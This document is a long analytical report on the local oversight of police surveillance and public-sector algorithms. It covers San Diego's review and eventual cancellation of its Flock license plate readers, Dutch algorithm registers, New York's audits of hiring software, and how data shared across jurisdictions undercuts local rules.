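San Diego's ordinance grew out of a dispute over streetlight cameras. About a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras, which its sustainability department promoted as a way to monitor traffic and parking. The police took more than a year to realize that 3,000 streetlights had cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes. Residents asked who could see the footage and whether the police were watching them. Civil rights groups, privacy advocates and technology experts formed a coalition, and the system went dark in 2020. This history comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA, a refugee and immigrant group in the coalition. The clause requiring approval for a new purpose is aimed at changes like the one from monitoring traffic and parking to solving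 crimes.

The council originally gave departments one year to get approval for the tools they already had. In 2023 the mayor's office counted more than 300 of them. The mayor's adviser Chloe Madison told the council that reviewing them across nine council districts would take about 2,700 community meetings, according to StateScoop's *Surveillance tech reporting rule pushed back 3 years in San Diego* (2023). That figure assumes that the city uses every tool in all nine districts and holds a separate meeting for each. Still, the city had not finished reviewing any of the tools, and the council voted unanimously to move the deadline from September 2023 to September 2026. Departments could keep using their existing tools in the meantime.

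The 2024 amendments aimed to make the ordinance easier to carry out. Under them, the board ranks existing tools by their potential effect on civil rights, and city staff then send the board at least one tool a month. At that minimum pace, sending 300 tools would take 25 years.

In practice the city went much faster with police tools, perhaps too fast. In December 2025 the council approved policies for 54 of them at one meeting. The public comments and the council's questions dealt largely with the license plate readers, so the other tools can't have received much attention that night. In April 2026 the board decided to write one report on the readers and another on the remaining 53 tools, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026). Concentrating on the most disputed tool makes sense for a small board, but it leaves less attention for the others.

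### Two votes on the same cameras

San Diego's second camera system combined 500 streetlight cameras from Ubicquia with Flock's license plate readers. The 2023 contract cost about $2 million a year.

In November 2025 the board reviewed the police department's annual report on the readers. An early version of its memo recommended approval on condition that the police make certain changes. The final version, San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), reversed the default and told the council to stop using the readers until the police had made them. The board wanted:

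- a written statement from Flock that it had followed the city's policy, shared no data without authorization and had no breaches;
- regular checks on Flock by someone qualified;
- a proper summary of residents' complaints, with answers;
- a written division of duties between the police and the city's technology department.

The memo shows how little the city knew about its own system. Nobody in the city appeared to be reading the security audits that Flock supplied, and one of them left out the standard criteria on privacy. The city had no paid privacy staff. The data was stored on Amazon's servers, and the board saw no practical way for an outsider to check who had looked at it, so it asked for a written statement, which it called a common and commercially reasonable solution. Such a statement is weak evidence, but the city can hold the vendor to it.

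A week later the council's public safety committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice, according to 10News. On December 9 the full council voted 5–3 to keep the readers, according to Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025). Police Chief Scott Wahl told members that the department had expanded its audits and tightened its rules on sharing data. Councilmember Raul Campillo argued that the policy protected data better than almost anyone in the room protected their own, given how much smartphones reveal. Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera, who voted no, thought it was dangerous to tell people they were safe when the council could not promise it.

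Support was already weak. The next day two council leaders, Joe LaCava and Kent Lee, asked the police to seek bids from other companies (Axios, *San Diego leaders push police to seek alternatives to Flock for surveillance*, 2025). In June 2026 four members tried to remove the contract from the city budget and fell one vote short, the news site Voice of San Diego reported. Councilmember Stephen Whitburn supplied the missing vote when he turned against Flock on October 13 (McWhinney, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*, 2026). Eight days later a committee voted unanimously to advance the cancellation. The same day, the police said officers could no longer give "other" as their reason for a search (Hargrove and Balc, *San Diego police will no longer use "other" as reason for searching*, 2026).

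Then news came out that the police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. The department said its internal affairs unit had used the readers in six misconduct investigations and that its policy allowed this. Campillo and another supporter, Marni von Wilpert, withdrew their support, which gave the opponents enough votes to override a veto. Mayor Todd Gloria announced that he would not veto a decision to end the contract. On November 16 the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the police's authorization to use the readers, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The council also voted 5–2 to end approval for the streetlight cameras. By noon the next day every officer had lost access except two administrators who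 were shutting the system down.

### What the ordinance contributed

The council could have ended the contract without the ordinance. The June budget vote would have cut off its funding if one more member had supported it, although the mayor could have tried to veto the cut. The campaign against the first streetlight cameras succeeded in 2020, two years before the ordinance existed.

Persuasion and embarrassment created the majority, not the November 2026 election. All three members who switched were already on the council in 2025 and had voted for the readers then, and Whitburn announced his change of mind three weeks before the election. The three may well have worried about voters, especially as cancellations were multiplying across the country.

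The misuse probably decided how large the majority was. The council seems to have learned of it from the news rather than from the department's annual report. The ordinance may have made the misuse easier, because one of its 17 exemptions covers technology the city uses to investigate its own employees. That exemption might cover tracking an officer, but it seems unlikely to cover tracking a member of the public. None of the board's four main demands dealt with internal investigations.

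The ordinance made a difference in three ways. It required the council to review the license plate readers every year, so opponents did not have to wait for the contract to expire, and LaCava could move the review from December to November when the news broke. It also put the board's criticisms on the public record a year before the council acted on them. And because the council withdrew permission for the technology as well as turning against the vendor, the police would have to return to the council before using another company's readers. Fitchburg's council, by contrast, dropped Flock and sent its police to find a replacement.

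The two votes also called for different kinds of judgment. In December 2025 the council had to decide, among other things, whether Flock's data was secure, which its own advisers said the city could not check. In November 2026 it had to decide whether residents could trust the police with the readers after the police had used them on a crime victim. Council members are much better equipped to answer the second question, because they hear from residents and can call in the police chief to explain. A council with one or two paid experts could better judge data security, and the board recommended that San Diego hire such people, as some other cities have.

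### Oakland and New York City

Oakland has one of the strongest ordinances. Its council must apply the same three-part test as San Diego's, which followed Oakland's model. The ordinance also bans secrecy agreements and gives the city no grace period to fix a violation before a lawsuit. The members of Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission are all volunteers with a demonstrated interest in privacy. The commission grew out of a campaign against a surveillance center at the Port of Oakland, so its members had relevant experience when the ordinance passed.

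Even so, Oakland's police were operating 292 license plate readers in 2025. That November, a council committee split 2–2 on a two-year, $2.25 million Flock contract to keep them running, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025). The tie stopped the contract from reaching the full council by that route. Here too, a carefully designed process let opponents object but left the decision to a few politicians who disagreed. A strong ordinance can't settle whether plate readers are worth their risks to privacy, and probably shouldn't.

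New York City's council has far less power. The POST Act, which it passed in June 2020, requires the police to disclose their surveillance tools and gives the public 45 days to send comments to the police commissioner. The council cannot reject a tool or rewrite the rules for using it because its authority over the police is limited.

Public anger can still get a surveillance system withdrawn. In August 2020 the New York police acquired Digidog, a 70-pound robot dog with cameras and AI. According to Southerland, a video of the robot walking beside officers spread on social media and caused such an outcry that the department gave it up after about half a dozen uses. But a video of a robot dog provokes anger unusually easily, and few people will ever see a database search. New Yorkers who object to one can only hope that the commissioner agrees with them, whereas opponents in San Diego could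 ask the nine council members to vote.

### Does review make surveillance respectable?

Southerland's article responds to a more radical criticism from people who want to abolish police surveillance altogether. They argue that an ordinance strengthens surveillance by making it look democratic, because once the police have completed the required steps, they can answer any complaint by saying that the public had its say and the council approved. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group, is among those who would rather dismantle surveillance tools than work on overseeing them.

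San Diego offers some support for this. Campillo defended the license plate readers in 2025 on the grounds that the review had produced a good policy. The council set aside the advice of the advisory board it had created. And on the night it ended the use of the readers, it renewed its approval of dozens of other police technologies.

Southerland accepts much of the criticism but still supports the ordinances. Activists can use the documents and hearings to build opposition, and cities can amend weak laws, so that a modest reform leads to larger ones. The coalition in San Diego did something like this. It made its case against the readers at the 2025 annual review and lost, then won at the next review.

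Opinions of the other renewals depend on what people want from the law. Ending two programs and keeping dozens looks like failure to an abolitionist, but someone who wants officers to wear body cameras and does not want the police to log every passing car might call it a success. A council that approves most requests is not necessarily a rubber stamp, since some of the requests may be good ones. A better test is whether its review changes the terms on which the police use a tool. In San Diego, review changed them somewhat. The police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use*, and the city's limits on access to the data were stricter than the state's.

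Fidler points out that without an ordinance, police departments usually decide on purchases internally, and federal programs often supply equipment without any local vote. Secrecy doesn't reduce police surveillance, though it may make a tool less democratically legitimate.

### Does review delay useful tools?

Supporters of the police complain instead that review takes time and holds back technology that solves crimes. In 2023 several San Diego residents called the process a waste of resources. One of them had attended a meeting on body-worn cameras with five residents and two police officers. Some reviews can take a department hundreds of hours, and San Diego's police say they are short of staff.

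The complaint about wasted time is fair, because a council learns very little from a public meeting with five residents, and holding nine of them for an uncontroversial tool makes no sense. The complaint about delay is weaker for tools the police already had. The police could keep using those tools for four years while the city postponed its reviews, so the public waited longer than the police did. New tools do have to wait for the meetings, the board and the council, but the 90-day limit on the board shortens this wait, and the emergency clause lets the police act without approval when someone's life is in danger.

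Cities could also share more of the work. Each city with an ordinance now examines much the same Flock system, usually with volunteers. One competent review of the company's security could serve all of them. San Diego already does a little of this by requiring its impact reports to describe other governments' experience with a tool.

Critics of the cameras have a harder time accounting for what a city loses when its council rejects them. San Diego's police told the council in 2025 that the readers had helped in about 600 investigations and led to more than 400 arrests, including those of six homicide suspects. They also said the readers contributed to a drop of more than 20% in vehicle theft between 2023 and 2024. If much of this is right, some crimes will go unsolved without the readers.

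The figures do not show how many of these cases the police would have solved anyway. The board noted that the readers had helped with 11 homicide cases, and asked how many homicides the city had in a year and how often the police had closed cases in the past. Vehicle theft might have fallen without the readers, which the police only began using in 2024. The council had none of the comparisons it needed, either when it kept the readers or when it ended their use.

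The shutdown allows a better comparison. Chula Vista, El Cajon, La Mesa, National City and Oceanside, all in San Diego County, were using Flock in December 2025. If they keep their readers and vehicle theft starts rising faster in San Diego than in those cities, the police will have a much stronger case to bring back to the council.

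## Do registers and published audits let residents judge AI?

An AI register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses. Unlike a surveillance-technology ordinance, under which a council receives information about a tool and can refuse it, a register informs everyone but leaves the decision with the department that runs the system. Supporters hope that residents, or journalists and watchdogs acting for them, will read the register and object to what they find.

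*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a count of 34 registers in the European Union. The Netherlands is a good place to see whether they work, because Amsterdam published one of the first two and the Dutch government now runs a national register and publishes detailed statistics on it.

### What an entry contains

The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Zylab Disclosure support* entry describes a document-review program that officials can use to search and group files, find duplicates and see quickly whether the information may be public. The entry also gives the program's status (in use), its start date (October 2025) and a contact address at the economics ministry. It lists the program under "other algorithms" rather than in either of the two more serious categories, high-risk systems and "impactful" algorithms. The "impact assessment" field is marked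 as empty.

An impact assessment is a document in which an organization works out beforehand whom a system might harm and how to prevent that harm. Dutch agencies mostly use two kinds, one on privacy and one on human rights. EU privacy law requires a privacy assessment when a use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

The organization that uses an algorithm writes its register entry. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023) describes six steps in which an organization lists its algorithms, sorts them by risk, writes an internal record of each, rewrites it for the public, publishes it and keeps it up to date. As Peljto and colleagues point out, no outsider has to verify the entry. Some organizations also have reasons to be vague. The Dutch competition authority told Digital Government, a government news site, that it cannot disclose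 all its algorithms in full because this could compromise its oversight.

### From eight entries to 1,450

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers on September 28, 2020. Helsinki listed four chatbots and a system for managing the city library's collection, The Next Web (2020) reported. Amsterdam listed a parking-control system, a program that sorts residents' complaints about public spaces, and an algorithm that estimates whether someone is letting a home to tourists illegally. The entries covered the data, the risks and the role of human staff, and people could send in comments (Wray, 2020, *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*). Both cities planned to add more systems that autumn, and Amsterdam said its register would eventually include all its algorithms.

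By August 2021 the two registers still had only eight entries in total. Amsterdam had removed two from its list, including one for software that recognized people's gait to check whether they kept their distance during the pandemic.

Growth came with the national register, which opened in December 2022. The first two counts below come from Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024), the third from a Dutch government letter to parliament, and the last two from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

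| Date | Entries in the national register |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 109 |
| February 2024 | 291 |
| January 1, 2025 | 675 |
| July 2025 | 1,034 |
| June 5, 2026 | 1,450 |

Amsterdam merged its register into the national one at the start of 2025 and had 69 entries there by June 2026. The interior ministry wants the national register to have 1,600 entries by the end of 2026, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026).

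### What the count leaves out

Registration is voluntary, and municipalities vary widely in how much they publish. Of the 342 Dutch municipalities, 195 had published something by June 2026, 89 had joined without publishing anything, and 58 had not joined. Residents of 43% of municipalities would therefore find nothing if they looked up their local government. Amsterdam, Utrecht, The Hague and Rotterdam accounted for about a fifth of the roughly 900 municipal entries.

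These numbers reflect how diligently organizations register their algorithms more than how much they use them. Asten, a municipality of fewer than 20,000 people, had 13 entries, while the city of Maastricht had none. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has said that smaller organizations often lag because they have limited capacity to manage new technology, but that does not explain why Maastricht had no entries.

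Chandni Bagchi's *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (2025), a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, compared the ten largest Dutch municipalities. It found that nearly all used parking checks and automated face comparison for passports, but only some listed them in their registers. Rotterdam's register had 18 entries when Bagchi counted, although the city's own auditors had identified at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms. By June 2026 the register had 28 entries.

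Breda had none, although the investigative news site Follow the Money had reported in 2024 that the city used dragnet methods to look for fraud and organized crime in poor neighborhoods, and made intrusive home visits based on the results. The city had no legal basis for this, and told the site that it had known so and continued anyway.

Two estimates from 2024 suggest how much was missing nationally. Only 5% of 433 AI systems that government bodies reported in a survey were in the register, according to the legal information service DataGuidance, though not all of them had to be. In December, Open State Foundation (2024), a Dutch transparency group, estimated that governments had published 2% of their impactful algorithms. The register has since doubled, but even if the impactful entries have kept pace, the share by that estimate would be only about 4%.

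Impact assessments are patchy too. Peljto and colleagues cite research by Esther Nieuwenhuizen of Utrecht University, which found that 5% of entries included a human rights assessment. On one day in March 2025, eight of the ten most recently changed entries in the Algorithm Register had an empty assessment field. One of the eight was for an algorithm that helps staff handle foreign companies' sales-tax returns, which the tax authority itself had classed as impactful. Ten welfare algorithms listed in the register that August all had a privacy assessment. All ten came from one foundation, the Inlichtingenbureau, which compares municipalities' lists of welfare recipients with other agencies' data. Samples of ten can't show the share for the whole register, but they suggest that completeness depends heavily on who fills in the form.

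### Comfort or discipline

Within a month of the 2020 launch, the philosopher Luciano Floridi published a letter praising the two cities. He thought registers could help people see AI as an ordinary public utility instead of something out of a film, and could let users monitor and influence the services. He also thought even the chance of being watched would improve what governments did.

Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, replied that the registers covered only uncontentious uses. Both had done fieldwork in the Netherlands, where a court had stopped a national system for detecting welfare fraud and the government had just fallen after the tax office wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The registers included no systems like these, and none that the police or private companies ran in the same streets. Cath and Jansen warned of "ethics theater", a visible safeguard that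 protects nobody. They also objected that listing a system after the city has adopted it skips the question of whether the city should have it.

The Dutch national register now includes sensitive systems that some doubted would ever be listed. It has 41 entries for high-risk systems and 653 for impactful algorithms, including ones that check whether a welfare recipient is in prison or shares a home. But entries can still omit important details. Amsterdam once used a model called ProKid+ to predict which young people were likely to commit crimes. The city has dropped the model, and the program it belonged to is in the register, but Bagchi noted that the entry does not make clear what kind of algorithm was involved.

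The best evidence for Floridi's view concerns the officials who write the entries. For *Algorithm Registers* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen interviewed 27 people who ran Dutch registers or might use them, and read 33 policy documents. Oversight authorities and watchdogs did not find the registers useful, and agencies chose selectively what to disclose. But completing the entries had what Nieuwenhuizen called a disciplining effect, because civil servants had to ask whether the system was justified, what law allowed it and how they were managing its risks. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that the registers were "a meaningful box-ticking exercise".

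Expecting an audience may improve officials' conduct even when hardly anyone reads the register. The evidence comes from interviews, however, and nobody has measured whether registered systems make fewer mistakes. The effect also fades if the organization loses interest. One of Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet's interviewees described agencies that want a register but do not provide the means to maintain it, so it becomes a token gesture.

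### Behind one entry

A single entry may still be useful to someone who knows how to read it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested this with Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies the welfare laws as coded rules, which legal experts check, and does not learn from data.

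The researchers drew a map of what the city had disclosed and added a few parts from other public documents. They then asked six people to correct the map and mark the gaps. Two worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two for civil society organizations.

The entry described the data, the laws behind the rules, the complaints procedure and the caseworker's final say. It disclosed nothing about the privacy and human rights assessments except that the city had done them. The participants could not tell who had taken part in the assessments, when they were done, or whether they covered the version now in use. They also could not tell how caseworkers used their final say. Caseworkers who depart from Avola's advice may have to justify it in writing to quality-control staff, which gives them a reason to follow it. One member of the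 ombudsman's staff thought the register gave an "illusion of explanatory power" and said that ombudsmen care more about what happened to the resident than about how the system works.

The city had also let the researchers read the human rights assessment. Its answer to how the city measured Avola's errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The researchers found no evidence that Avola violated anyone's rights. But neither a resident nor the ombudsman would have an error rate to cite as evidence that a refusal was part of a pattern. The study was small and included no welfare applicants.

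*The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper, reports that Rotterdam's auditors could not work out whom the city's register was for. It proposes using registers to direct readers to fuller documents kept elsewhere. This is sensible for experts, provided that the documents exist and officials hand them over.

Bits of Freedom used the Dutch freedom of information law to ask the ten largest municipalities for impact assessments and bias tests of their fraud-detection and risk-profiling algorithms. The law allows four weeks for a decision, with a possible two-week extension. Nijmegen and Groningen answered promptly. Amsterdam and Utrecht were three to four months late but released by far the most documents. Rotterdam ignored a formal warning, then published some files without comment seven months after the request. The Hague and Breda had sent nothing after more than six months. Tilburg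 had 13 algorithms in the register but no privacy assessment for any of them. Eindhoven first called the request too large, then reported that it used no such algorithms.

In the end, Bagchi could study 11 algorithms from four cities. The files contained information that no register entry would have revealed. For example, in the minutes of an ethics discussion about an Amsterdam anti-poverty project, officials admitted that they were still looking for a legal basis and were acting ahead of the legislature.

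### What stopped Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed closer review for possible fraud or error. A June 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review reported that in early tests the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers adjusted the training data to correct this. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed checking. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on welfare, had opposed the project, and the alderman in charge ended it.

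The register played no visible part in this decision. An entry could have told residents that the city was trying out a model, but the evidence against the model came from the city's own trial. The results reached a politician who could stop the project and had already heard objections from people it would affect. Local testing and debate led to the decision while the project was still easy to stop.

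The debate had gaps, though. Amsterdam's Court of Audit examined Smart Check in 2023 and concluded that the city's leaders were not making the hard political choices about whether to use certain algorithms. According to documents that Bagchi obtained, people filled in 95% of welfare applications unclearly or incompletely. A better form might have made the model unnecessary, which a bias test cannot show.

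Smart Check may also be an exception. In *Catching the bad apples to keep up the good work*, Kersing, Oldenhof and colleagues (2025) searched the council and committee meetings of one large Dutch city from 2016 to 2023 for discussion of data-driven technology in welfare and employment services. Such discussions were rare and mostly followed a scandal or outside criticism. Council members and aldermen said they lacked time and knowledge. Officials also dealt with the technical, ethical and political parts of the subject in separate documents and meetings, so nobody had an overview of the whole system. San Diego's council could not avoid the subject, because its ordinance brings the police department's tools back before it every year.

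### One database for the whole Union

The EU's AI Act will make part of this voluntary disclosure mandatory. Companies will have to enter most high-risk systems in a single EU database before selling them. Public authorities will have to register their own use of such systems and add summaries of the rights and privacy assessments that the law requires of them. These requirements are part of the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed until December 2027.

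Residents of Maastricht and Asten would then have the same right to information, but about far fewer systems. High-risk systems make up under 3% of the entries in the Dutch register, 41 out of 1,450, though the true share may be larger because each agency classifies its own systems. Most of the algorithms Bagchi studied were simple filters, such as one that finds everyone whose savings exceed the limit for welfare. Peljto and colleagues report a worry that such programs could fall outside the Act's definition of AI, although they can cost someone an income. The European Commission counts some rule-based expert systems as AI and excludes simple statistical methods, but its guidelines acknowledge that no complete list is possible.

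The EU will keep the police and migration entries in its database of high-risk AI systems closed to the public. A San Diego resident can therefore read more about the local police's license plate readers than an Amsterdam resident will find in the EU database about a high-risk police system.

A country can keep a broader register alongside the EU database, so in practice the database sets a minimum. Germany has no federal register, but one proposal would create a national register that includes systems below the high-risk threshold and connects to the EU database. Peljto and colleagues turned the proposal into a checklist and applied it to Germany's two main existing platforms. They found gaps mainly in the information on training data and risk assessments.

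### Published audits of hiring software

Dutch registers cover governments, while New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, applies to private employers and requires the tools to be tested as well as described. An independent auditor must test each tool yearly for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

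The main figure in the summary is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although general discrimination law still applies. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

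The first large check on compliance came within a year. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look at 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

This does not prove that the rest broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring. A company that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that the rules do not apply to it, or may be ignoring them, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair,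 or employers with worse results may not have published their audits.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received two in the law's first two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

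The missing notices may help explain why there were so few complaints. A job applicant can hardly complain about a tool without knowing that the employer used one, and nearly all the employers the students visited lacked the notice that should reveal it. The companies with the most to hide were therefore the least likely to draw a complaint. The audit was an early look at a new law, and the department could start checking companies on its own initiative. But two complaints in two years, in a city with millions of workers, are no evidence that employers were complying.

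### Information for people who cannot refuse

Welfare applicants and job seekers can't do much with a register entry or an impact ratio unless somebody else acts on it. Shoppers can use published facts about a product because they can buy another one, but a welfare applicant has to deal with the city where they live, and a job seeker who avoids every employer with a screening tool has fewer jobs to apply for.

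Nieuwenhuizen therefore suggests writing registers for watchdogs and oversight authorities rather than the general public. The State Comptroller's work supports this, since a few auditors with access to the department's files learned more about hiring tools than applicants had from two years of publication. Experts would need more information than the register now gives them. Bits of Freedom wants the Dutch government to make registration compulsory and require municipalities to publish their impact assessments. That would have spared Bagchi months of waiting and let the ombudsman's staff see that Avola had no error rate.

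Compulsory publication would also strengthen the one effect that the Dutch studies offer some support for, which is that organizations become more disciplined when they have to write down what a system is for and what law allows it. It would do less to stop an organization that knows of a problem and goes ahead anyway. Breda's data protection officer advised against the city's searches of poor neighborhoods but had no power to stop them, and the city ignored the advice.

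## Does a local decision hold when data crosses the border?

A city council can decide whether to put license plate readers on its streets. It has less control over the records they produce, because police hundreds of miles away may be able to search them.

### How a shared network works

A town that signs up with Flock gets cameras and an account. Software reads the plate in each picture and identifies the vehicle's make, color and details such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker. The records go into a central database that Flock hosts, although the company says each customer owns its own data. Flock calls one customer's cameras and software a "network".

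*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) describes the settings police departments can use to share their records. A department can keep its records to itself, share them with agencies it picks individually, or open them to every agency within a certain distance, in the state, or in the country. Checking a single box turns on the nationwide setting, called National Lookup. Shops and neighborhood associations can also buy cameras and share their records with the police.

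Each month Flock gives a department one log of its own officers' searches and another of searches by outsiders. The second log is the town's main way to notice misuse. It lists who searched, when, for which plate and for what stated reason, but not whether the search found anything.

Outside agencies can also use a town's cameras without searching past records, through *hotlists*, lists of wanted plates that the system checks against each passing car. Maass (2026), in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, raised the possibility that immigration enforcement uses hotlists too.

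### One search from Texas

In May 2025 a man called the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, and reported that his partner had ended a pregnancy with pills about two weeks earlier. A sergeant looked up the woman's address in a commercial database, identified her car and searched for its plate in Flock's camera network. He gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". According to records EFF obtained, his first search covered the past week on 17,684 cameras. His second covered a month on 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks, including some in Illinois and Washington, where the law protects abortion.

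The police department in Prosser, Washington, owned one of those networks. Flock's software checked the woman's plate against Prosser's records along with those of the other networks and returned matches from Dallas. If she had driven through Prosser that month, the sergeant would also have seen where and when. Nobody in Prosser had to approve the search, and the department's only notice of it was a line in its log.

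The Texas sergeant saw less than the number of cameras suggests, because the system returned records only for the plate he entered. But a Prosser driver's privacy still depended on whom the sergeant chose to look for, whether or not Prosser or Washington approved of his reason.

The sheriff said his deputies were checking on the woman's welfare, and Flock repeated his account. But the lead detective's sworn statement described a death investigation, and deputies had asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The prosecutors said Texas law did not allow a charge.

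### Searches that broke local rules

A nationwide setting let federal agencies search one of Mountain View's license plate cameras for about three months. A statewide setting, which was on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras until January 5, 2026, was the larger problem. The city had approved about 75 California agencies to search its records, but Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026) counted more than 250 others that searched them without approval, making roughly 600,000 searches in about a year.

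Many of those were probably statewide searches for cars that never came near Mountain View, so the number of local drivers whose records outsiders saw must be far smaller, though nobody can say by how much. The police blacked out the reasons for the searches before releasing the logs, and Flock had not kept its own records of the federal access, according to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026). The police audited the system regularly but mostly checked their own officers.

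San Francisco's police let out-of-state agencies search their data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025, although California law forbids such sharing. *Feds 'improperly' accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) reported that a later audit found 299 improper searches in a year. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but the drop suggests that closing direct access stops most of these searches. The remaining searches are harder to stop. *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2026) described them as searches on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies, which means that someone with permission ran them for someone without it.

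The University of Washington researchers requested records from 48 police agencies in the state and received them from about three dozen. They sorted federal immigration agencies' access in 2025 into three routes.

| Route | How it works | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | A department shares its records directly with Border Patrol | At least 8 departments |
| Back door | Border Patrol searches records that a department never explicitly agreed to share with it | At least 10 departments |
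| Side door | An officer with access runs a search for a federal agency | A few cases inside Washington, thousands by police in other states |

A department's sharing list did not reliably show who could search its data. In the appendix, five departments with complete records listed no partners outside Washington, yet outsiders still ran immigration-related searches on the data of three of them, Lynnwood, Prosser and Renton. Renton's list named 91 organizations that shared records with it, but its own officers' searches reached as many as 6,511 networks. The researchers could not tell whether departments had checked the National Lookup box without understanding it or whether Flock had let Border Patrol in some other way.

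Few departments seem to have monitored outside searches of their records. Sedro-Woolley told the researchers it had no logs to release because it had never run the reports. Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies* reports that officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood learned of Border Patrol's searches from the university, although Auburn and Lakewood had shared their records directly with Border Patrol. All three cities then changed their programs.

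Elsewhere, local and state police ran most of the searches for immigration agencies. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* found more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. The lookups appeared in the logs of one police department, in Danville, Illinois. In August 2026, S.T.O.P., a New York privacy group, documented similar searches by police in four places in the state, including Beacon, across the Hudson from Newburgh.

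### What Flock changed

Flock first said that its customers were responsible. In June 2025 its chief executive, Garrett Langley, called data sharing "a local decision". Two months later Langley (2025), in *Ensuring Local Compliance*, admitted that the company had run pilot programs with Customs and Border Protection (which includes Border Patrol) and Homeland Security Investigations. He wrote that Flock had given out inaccurate information and had lacked separate permissions for federal users. The company paused the pilots, labeled federal accounts as such and stopped adding them to statewide or nationwide searches.

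Flock Safety went further in California. According to an email it sent to police there (Flock Safety, 2026), it turned off National Lookup in March 2025, blocked new sharing with agencies in other states that June, and in July began using a filter to reject searches whose stated reason contained words about immigration or reproductive care. Despite these steps, Mountain View's statewide setting stayed on for months afterwards.

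The changes Flock announced in August 2026 apply across the country. By January 1, officers must link each search to a case in their department's records, and software must lock out anyone whose searches look abnormal until the department reviews them. Each customer can also choose which types of crime outsiders may search its data for, according to ABC11's *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026). An emergency override remains, and the system flags its use for review.

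The filter on stated reasons is the weakest of these controls. Journalists and researchers found the immigration searches because officers had typed "ICE". Once the filter blocks that word, an officer who wants to help a federal colleague has a reason to type "investigation" instead, which removes the evidence from the log. Requiring a case number makes casual misuse harder, but it would not have stopped the Texas searches, which had a genuine one.

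Keeping data for a shorter time works better because it does not depend on anyone's honesty. If every network had deleted its records after seven days, the Texas sergeant's month-long search would have returned only the last week of records. But Flock is recommending the seven-day limit to police, not requiring it, according to Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026).

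### Facial recognition by request

City bans on facial recognition have the same weakness, and evading them takes even less technology, since a detective can email a photograph to a colleague in the next city.

After San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition, other cities adopted their own, including Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and Austin. Two of the broadest restrictions were later loosened. In 2021, Virginia passed a law that stopped local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval. The next year, legislators allowed it for a list of purposes if the software scored at least 98% accuracy in federal tests, but kept a ban on tracking people live. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, then let police use it to investigate violent crimes in July 2022.

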